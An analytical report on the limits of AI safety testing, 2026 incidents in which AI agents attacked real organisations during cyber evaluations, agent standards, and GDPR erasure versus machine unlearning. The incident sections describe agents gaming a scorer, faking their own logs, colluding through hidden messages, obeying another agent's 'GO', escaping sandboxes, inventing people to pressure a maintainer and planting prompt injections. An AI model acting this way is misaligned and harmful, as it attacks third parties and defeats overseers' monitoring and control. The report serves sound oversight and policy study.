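The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it concluded that it was. It does not show that the model behaved differently as a result, or that it could tell tests from real work. A model that raised the possibility in every conversation, including those with paying customers, would score just as high. To learn whether the model can tell the difference, researchers would need to know how often it raises the possibility in ordinary use. To learn whether the belief affects its behavior, they would need an experiment that changes the belief while keeping the task the same. Still, if a model nearly always considers that it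 might be in a test, its good conduct in that test is weak evidence of how it would behave when it believed the situation was real.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

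Good behavior in a safety test deserves less weight than bad behavior. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested, and the scores alone are consistent with both.

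### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also combine test results with other evidence into a written argument about overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed examples. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, says that the report is 186 pages long and that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

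Anthropic builds its case from eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. In support, the company cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. Anthropic also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model were misaligned. It lists as one limitation that its models may be more aware of being tested than it believes.

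METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

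METR can consistently agree with Anthropic's rating of "low" and reject the argument for it. If Anthropic's methods would probably have given the same rating to a more dangerous model, the rating adds little to what METR already believed. METR did accept that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims, but this reassurance is temporary because developers are working hard to make each new model stronger.

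Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reading the report was enough to judge whether its argument held up, but it was a weaker basis for judging how risky the models were. METR's criticism of the evidence is therefore better supported than its agreement about the risk.

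METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in a May review of the risk from AI systems automating AI research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that the company's February report did not contain enough evidence to establish this. METR had far better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November and drew on extensive unpublished data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This would have been hard to tell from test scores because Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models did so well on them that the tests could no longer distinguish one level of ability from the next.

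Some of the most reassuring evidence appears only once a model is in use. In March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it based its confidence partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. In a June progress report, METR (2026) suggests assessing a whole company at regular intervals, which it considers much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. Regular assessments would also cover models that a company uses internally before the public can.

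Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies may have trained models merely to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their underlying evidence, so that competitors can copy what works and other scientists can check the evaluators. Shared technical standards would have to build on that evidence.

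### What the written guidance covers

Public bodies have started with the parts of testing that are easiest to describe. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, drafted AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices in the draft are voluntary. The Princeton researchers also submitted their own findings on the reliability of AI agents, which may succeed on average but still fail unpredictably from one run to the next.

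A companion document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. Simple margins of error can mislead when some questions are much harder than others, or when a model attempts each question several times. NIST recommends considering a type of statistical model that estimates differences in question difficulty together with each AI model's ability. NIST tested this method on 22 AI models and three common benchmarks, and reports that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Similar statistical care would help with figures such as AISI's cheating rates, but it would not determine what rate is acceptable.

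NIST has also begun testing models with data that developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will start with models that interpret images as well as text. Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers in training, but the model could still detect that it is being tested.

International guidance is even narrower on the points where METR found Anthropic's evidence weak. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that does not cover building evaluations, interpreting their results, adversarial testing of safeguards, or testing agents. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft and a METR protocol.

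ISO and IEC published a technical report on testing AI-based systems, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, in 2020, before ChatGPT. A 2022 specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, covers the performance of classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong. They have since begun a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, which includes work on red teaming, where people deliberately try to make a system fail. A standards committee can describe how to plan and record such an exercise, but it has no accepted basis for deciding how many failed attacks would show that a model is safe.

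Pre-release testing therefore has two of the gaps. Testers already know how to report uncertainty, keep questions secret and search transcripts for cheating, so a standard could require all three fairly soon. But there is no proven method that a standard could describe for ruling out misalignment in a model that may recognise that it is being tested, so there would be a feasibility gap if a law demanded such proof.

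### What imperfect tests can still do

Despite these limits, the tests are useful. SecureBio's tests led OpenAI to correct GPT-6.2 Astra before release. AISI's evaluation of Mythos 5 exposed conduct that would be unacceptable in a released product, even though the model often took its targets to be simulated. Tests that miss some faults can still catch serious ones, and a company that skipped testing because the methods are immature would learn of those faults from its customers.

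Tests also let evaluators compare models. UK AISI could chart the growth of cyber and biology abilities only because it had tested many models. Even if a test underestimates ability, its scores will still rise as ability rises, provided it underestimates every model by the same amount.

The comparison fails when the error changes from model to model. Conduct scores are more vulnerable to this than capability scores, which are fairly well protected, at least while people can check transcripts for cheating and testers put similar effort into each model. If each generation recognises tests more often than the last, its conduct scores may improve even though its behaviour elsewhere does not. A bad result can therefore justify delaying a release or adding safeguards, but a good result on conduct needs support from evidence that does not depend on the model failing to recognise the test.

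## AI agents that acted outside their instructions in 2026

Over two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests without being told to. The testers had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and were relying on the test environment or the models' training to prevent harm.

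### Why filtering text is not enough

A chatbot only produces replies, and someone has to act on them before they can help with an attack. A filter that checks replies is therefore well placed to prevent misuse. An agent also has tools to run commands, open websites, send messages or change files. It chooses each step based on the last result, often with nobody watching.

The text of a single step may reveal little about its purpose. Programs routinely create folders, and few filters would flag this, but in July OpenAI's agents used folder names to send one another messages. Whether a step is acceptable can also depend on facts outside the text, such as who owns a server and whether the owner agreed to a test.

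Agents also read a lot of material that their users did not write. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material, and the agent treats them as commands. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's emails, one of which contains an order to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger, written in white letters on a white background. The user never sees the order and is the victim of the attack, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user attacks the model.

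Prompt injection has no complete fix because a language model receives the user's request and any text it reads, such as an email, as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to obey only the user, but like refusal, this is a learned tendency that clever wording can defeat. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that programmers can stop SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but language models have no such separation. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the defences' inventors had mostly reported attack success rates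 near zero.

A developer can still limit the damage a deceived agent can do, for instance by denying it access to bank statements or making it ask before it sends anything. These limits make the agent less useful, so developers face constant commercial pressure to relax them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers wrote it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

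In early July OpenAI was testing these models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness offered no way in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

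OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet, but it let them install software through Artifactory, a shared package service. Agents stuck on impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents there, and on 8 July one of them left a message asking for help. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do this. The agents spent the following days trying to fool this nonexistent check by tampering with the target software, the scoring and the records of their own actions.

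The agents turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers, and about 700 agents joined in. They eventually ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

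The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because of the harm it might do, then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as authorisation. The agent obeyed a source with no right to give it orders, which is the weakness that prompt injection exploits, although no attacker had planted this message. A few agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. However, Redwood Research and METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it.

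On 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, an alert about unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own network led the company to discover their activity. By then the agents had moved on to that network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI had not realised that its own agents were responsible.

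There had been earlier warnings. Agents had left messages for one another during training since 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. The security team closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service before the tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

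Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and ruled out questions about how well its safeguards worked. Outsiders have therefore established fairly well what the agents did, but the explanation of why nobody stopped them comes mostly from OpenAI. The researchers could not query the main model. They also had far too many transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. Readers can be more confident in the researchers' counts of agents and messages than in their account of why the agents acted as they did.

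### The incidents at UK AISI and Anthropic

The AISI evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report*. It deliberately gave the models internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

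In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also planted prompt injections where it expected other companies' AI coding tools to read them. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

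The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so agents acted outside their instructions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five. That proportion is a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. A faulty prompt also made some tasks look impossible without breaking the rules.

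After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models' instructions had wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

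| Tester | How agents reached the internet | What revealed the problem | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Through flaws in a shared software service | An alert about credentials on OpenAI's own network | Eight days after agents first ran commands at Hugging Face |
| UK AISI | With AISI's permission | An alert about data leaving through an anonymity network | Up to three days |
| Anthropic and its partner | Through a setting left open by mistake | A search of old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure | Found only in retrospect |

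UK AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alert, but the alert came from general security monitoring after the agent had already been active. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

Cyber tests reward persistence and looking for ways around obstacles, so they may bring out conduct that is rare in ordinary work. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also described milder cases outside these tests, some of them on US government websites. Claude had submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed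 Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations.

### What failed and what the testers changed

OpenAI had safeguards that might have stopped the attack but had not applied them to these tests. Its monitors covered most of its internal coding agents and many training runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Both findings are retrospective, and OpenAI had improved its monitor using what it learned from the incident. They are good evidence that OpenAI could have caught this attack but weaker evidence that it would catch a different one.

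OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation that uses tools and involves models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the internet off by default, verify this before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor the model continuously. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is none. A model told there is no internet can explain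 away a real website as part of the simulation, and Anthropic suspects that this happened.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had made three changes and could resume most of its evaluations:

- tighter controls on internet access, which staff must now justify instead of granting by default;
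- monitoring that watches an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block forbidden actions;
- a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments, with added checks that the intended solution works.

All three organisations also blame impossible or faulty tasks, and Anthropic has tested part of that explanation. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is fairly strong evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such conduct, but it does not establish that rewarding cheating caused the July incidents, and Anthropic does not claim that it was the only cause.

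In a UK AISI evaluation published on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The attacks were simulated, but they suggest that testers should design test environments on the assumption that the model will misbehave, because better training may come too slowly to rely on.

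### The rules that applied

The AI Act has no category for agents. The European Commission, through its AI Act Service Desk, says they don't need one because the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover them. Uuk (2026) summarises the consequences in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. An agent that talks to people or generates content has had to meet the transparency rules since 2 August 2026, and one with a high-risk use will have to meet the high-risk requirements once those apply. Autonomy and access to tools can also affect whether the underlying model counts as posing systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

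The law's definitions establish whether it covers agents, but they give a provider little idea of what to build. They don't specify, for example, whether it is acceptable for an email assistant to obey one hidden instruction in a thousand. A law that demanded complete resistance to prompt injection would create a gap between the legal requirement and what is feasible.

It is also doubtful how much of the July conduct the Act covered. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI never meant to market the model behind most of the attack, and it thought it was running a sealed test. The drafters probably did not consider whether an accidental attack on a live company turns a laboratory exercise into real-world testing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes the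 Commission's powers to demand access to the most advanced models, which began only on 2 August.

Britain relies on AI companies to cooperate. UK AISI cannot compel them to share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In the United States, California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack.

### What agent standards ask for

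NIST's CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards, open protocols and research into agents' security and identity. A NIST concept paper from the same month covers how an organisation should identify its agents and authorise and record their actions. Both set an agenda but impose no requirements.

ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, announced the standard EN 304 223 in January 2026. It sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI systems under 13 principles. Among other things, organisations must limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs, log its actions, monitor its behaviour and plan for incidents. It is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act. It is also meant for systems that will be deployed, so it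 is not well suited to an internal research model.

The usual list of controls looks sensible but incomplete in light of the July incidents. The clearest example is giving each agent a distinct identity, which would have helped OpenAI trace which agent was doing what on Artifactory. It would have done less for Hugging Face, where agents used real users' credentials, or for the maintainer whom AISI's agent approached under invented names, because an agent that poses as a person does not present its agent credentials.

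Limits on permissions would have helped AISI most, since its agents needed the internet only to download tools but could use it for anything. OpenAI's agents needed permission to install software for their work, and they used little more than that permission to send messages. Narrow permissions protect only as well as the software that enforces them, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in that software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* therefore lists keeping security controls independent of one another among its lessons.

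Logs are not enough if the agent can alter them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked entries, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes it found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI also had transcripts of the attack for days before anyone looked at them. A useful standard would require records that the agent cannot reach, and a person or system to read them in time.

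All the testers could stop their agents, but they did not learn promptly of a reason to do so, and they had no rule about who decides. A standard could adopt a requirement like OpenAI's 30-minute limit, because an auditor can check it by raising a false alarm and timing the response. It is less certain that 30 minutes is short enough, because hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within a day, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

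Much of this problem comes from a lack of standards, since the testers arrived at similar measures and could put several of them in place within weeks. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, and states that AISI does not want to impose requirements. Until such standards exist, a company that tests a dangerous agent can choose how well to contain it, and the organisations the agent might attack have no say.

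## Erasing personal data from trained models

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. Article 17 gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, for example if it had no lawful reason to hold them. Article 16 lets people have false data corrected, and Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. An organisation normally has one month to answer a request, and can take two more if the request is complex. Article 17 has exceptions, including for some research, but unlike the AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content, it does not contain the softening words "as far as technically feasible".

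Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, tried to use these rights after ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for him. OpenAI told him it could not prevent the error, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). It could only block certain prompts, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports.

### Why there is no record to delete

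A program can find and delete a person's record in a database, but a model's parameters contain no such record, because training on many documents adjusts the same parameters. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, describes each piece of data's contribution as diffuse and notes that researchers are still working on ways to trace it.

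The training data can be hard to search too. *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which handles complaints about OpenAI from across the EU, concerns a person who asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training. OpenAI replied that it had no index linking its training data to individuals. It could search for a specific identifier, but that would miss other mentions of the person. A search for their email address found nothing. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs, and the commission closed the case. The recorded settlement includes no change to any existing model.

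A model can produce personal data that was not in its training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a phone number that a model may still generate from what it has learned about other numbers, even if a developer removes every document that contains it. The model might also infer someone's health by combining data about similar people with details in a user's prompt.

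Sometimes the information is false. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Presumably no training document contained this story, so even if OpenAI had deleted everything about Holmen, a similar answer would still have been possible.

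### Four ways to answer a request

The surest way to remove a document's influence is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models, though CNIL suggests that developers can handle many requests in one periodic retraining. The developer must also decide which documents a request covers and find them. If someone asks for their photographs to be removed from an image generator's training data, it is unclear whether that includes family photographs or those with the person in the background.

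A developer can make deletion less expensive by planning for it. It can divide the training data into parts, train a separate component on each part, and combine the components' answers. After a deletion request, it retrains only the component that used the deleted data. Bogen and colleagues call such methods structural removal. These methods give the same guarantee as full retraining, but a developer cannot apply them to a model already trained in the ordinary way, and they are still very expensive for large generative models.

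Approximate unlearning is further training that tries to make an existing model behave as if it had never seen the data. A simple version reverses the usual training on the unwanted text, adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts it less well. Other versions also train on text the model should remember. Approximate unlearning takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, but for generative models there is usually no proof that the information is gone, and the process can damage unrelated knowledge.

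An output filter blocks or alters a model's answers without changing the model itself. A filter that blocks a particular name has to store that name, so the company keeps some of the data the person wanted erased. CNIL warns that a list of blocked people could also help an attacker work out who had objected. It prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data in answers.

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data and suppressing outputs are different aims, and that neither can replace the other. A model whose outputs are filtered may still contain the data, and one retrained without the data may still produce something similar. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because people's own photographs include the character. This example concerns copyright, but a private person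 who appears in other people's photographs would have the same problem.

The relevant aim depends on the complaint. Someone who never agreed to the use of their data wants it out of the training set, and may not care what the model generates. Holmen needs the model never to generate the false story again.

### Unlearned facts that return

Researchers often test unlearning on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Information about these authors can enter a model only through the researchers' own training, which makes it easier to check what unlearning has removed.

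*BLADE* (2026) compares a new unlearning method with seven others on the TOFU benchmark. The researchers made a model with three billion parameters unlearn the smallest of three sets of facts, and an AI judge scored how much the model still revealed, zero being best. Over five runs, the new method averaged 0.010, its closest rival 0.615, and plain reverse training 1.335. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on the forgotten material for one pass. Both the new method and its closest rival did worse afterwards, so a near-perfect score before fine-tuning did not mean that the forgetting would last.

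This test is harsh because the fine-tuning supplies the missing facts, so even a model that had never seen them could learn them. A fairer test includes such a model for comparison. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made that comparison using TOFU and Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Models treated with three common unlearning methods recovered the facts rapidly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining without the facts. The gap between the unlearned and retrained models suggests that the unlearned models had kept something that helped them relearn.

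Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also restore facts it had unlearned. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers made a model unlearn a set of facts, then fine-tuned it on separate data that did not include the facts they were testing for. The model tended to recover those facts anyway, which the researchers attribute largely to similar sentence structure in the two sets of data. Accidental recovery matters more for privacy law than a deliberate attack does, because companies routinely fine-tune their models and could undo an erasure without noticing.

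*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why further training can bring back knowledge that was removed from a model. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that vary a lot in some directions and only slightly in others. Existing unlearning methods mostly alter the directions with the most variation, and later training easily reverses those changes. A method that targeted the directions with less variation significantly reduced the recovery of removed knowledge in tests on cyber and biology.

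Models do not always fully recover unlearned knowledge. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retaught models did better than unlearned ones but did not match the original, especially when the researchers had unlearned 30% to 50% of the material. Unlearning weakens a model's knowledge, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as erasure.

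### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose model is anonymous need not erase anything from it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, set out a test in December 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal them. A model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

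- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

The assessment covers every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An output filter can help with the second condition, but it does nothing against someone who has the model's parameters. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher testing than one that only a company's staff can use.

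The developer has to document its case. If the documentation does not convince an authority, the authority may find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. The Opinion sets no figure for how unlikely extraction must be. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July for public consultation, states that the likelihood must be "insignificant", though not necessarily zero. It adds that anonymous data can become personal again as techniques for identifying people improve, which means that a model that passes today could later fail even if its parameters have not changed.

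If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, authorities can order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, if this is proportionate. They may consider technical and financial feasibility. The EDPB also lists unlearning and output filters among the safeguards, beyond those the GDPR already requires, that can help a developer justify its use of personal data.

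For individual requests, CNIL considers retraining the most effective answer, but accepts filters when retraining would be disproportionate, if the developer shows that the filters are robust. In one of its examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that properly informs users about public figures' roles. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. CNIL warns that if unlearning methods improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

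The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft from July, covers data that developers collect from the internet. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the EDPB's admission that models cannot easily unlearn, but argues that the requirements do not always reflect it. According to Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping*, the EDPB draws on a court ruling about search engines for especially sensitive data. A developer may be able to justify processing such data if the processing resembles a search engine's and the developer takes measures, such as output filters, within its "responsibilities, powers, and capabilities".

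### Complaints without a ruling on the merits

Schrems's organisation, noyb, filed the complaint about the date of birth in Austria in April 2024. The case went to Ireland, and noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in late 2025. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik had filed a similar complaint in August 2023. CPO Magazine reported that Poland's authority had opened an investigation after OpenAI refused to correct a false biography.

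noyb's *Complaint* (2025) on Holmen's behalf went to Norway's authority in March 2025 and relies on the duty of accuracy. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian case is known to have produced a decision.

Holmen's case also shows how hard it is to establish what a model contains. Journalists could not reproduce the false story on ChatGPT or four other chatbots, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web, and noyb accepted that it no longer called Holmen a murderer. But noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system (Dawn, 2025). The failed attempts don't refute this, since search results can hide what the model would otherwise generate, but noyb had not shown it either.

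On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the one large penalty, a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on OpenAI in November 2024. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the Italian case the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. None of these cases has settled whether a filter satisfies a person's right to erasure or correction.

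### Does a filter satisfy the duty?

Authorities that accept filters are mostly redefining the duty to erase personal data, since CNIL describes filters as dealing with some of a model's effects without deleting data from it. This narrows the gap between what is required and what is technically feasible by lowering the requirement, in the hope that better methods will eventually allow a stricter one.

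One precedent is a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results about a person without necessarily deleting the underlying data. The comparison is imperfect because a search engine mostly points to pages that other people publish, whereas an AI developer chooses the training data and builds the model.

A reliable filter would give Holmen most of what he needs. It would help Schrems less, since blocking a wrong date of birth does not make the model give the right one. It would do almost nothing for a person who objects to being in the training data at all.

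CNIL's condition that nobody can circumvent the filter also creates a new feasibility gap if authorities apply it literally, because UK AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Bogen and colleagues expect authorities to ask instead whether the developer made a reasonable effort, judged partly by how hard it is to extract the information. That test is more realistic, but someone has to decide how hard extraction must be.

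### What a removal standard would have to measure

The natural yardstick is a model retrained without the data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) gives the unlearned model and the retrained one the same further training, then compares them. The paper studies models of networks of facts rather than chatbots, but the idea carries over. In simplified form:

*leakage = recall of the unlearned model after fine-tuning − recall of the retrained model after the same fine-tuning*

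Recall here means the share of the forgotten facts that a model gets right. Suppose both models get 5 of 100 facts right at first. If the unlearned model gets 40 right after fine-tuning and the retrained model still gets 5, the leakage is 35 percentage points, which the first test would have missed.

Unlearning is meant to avoid the cost of retraining, so a standard could hardly require a retrained model for every erasure request. It could require developers to show that a method works on smaller models first, but they would need evidence that the results hold for larger ones. They would also need several retrained models for comparison, because training is partly random and two models trained on the same data can answer differently.

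A standard would need to cover more than leakage:

- which documents the developer targeted, including copies and paraphrases;
- whether testers could extract the data through questions or from the parameters;
- whether the data returned after both harmless and hostile fine-tuning;
- how much other knowledge the model lost.

It should report the performance of any output filter separately, so that a good filter cannot pass for removal.

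CNIL's *PANAME* describes an 18-month project with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners to build a shared software library for privacy tests on AI models. Common tests would make developers' results easier to compare, but regulators would still have to decide how much leakage counts as "insignificant".

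## Marking AI-generated text and images under EU law

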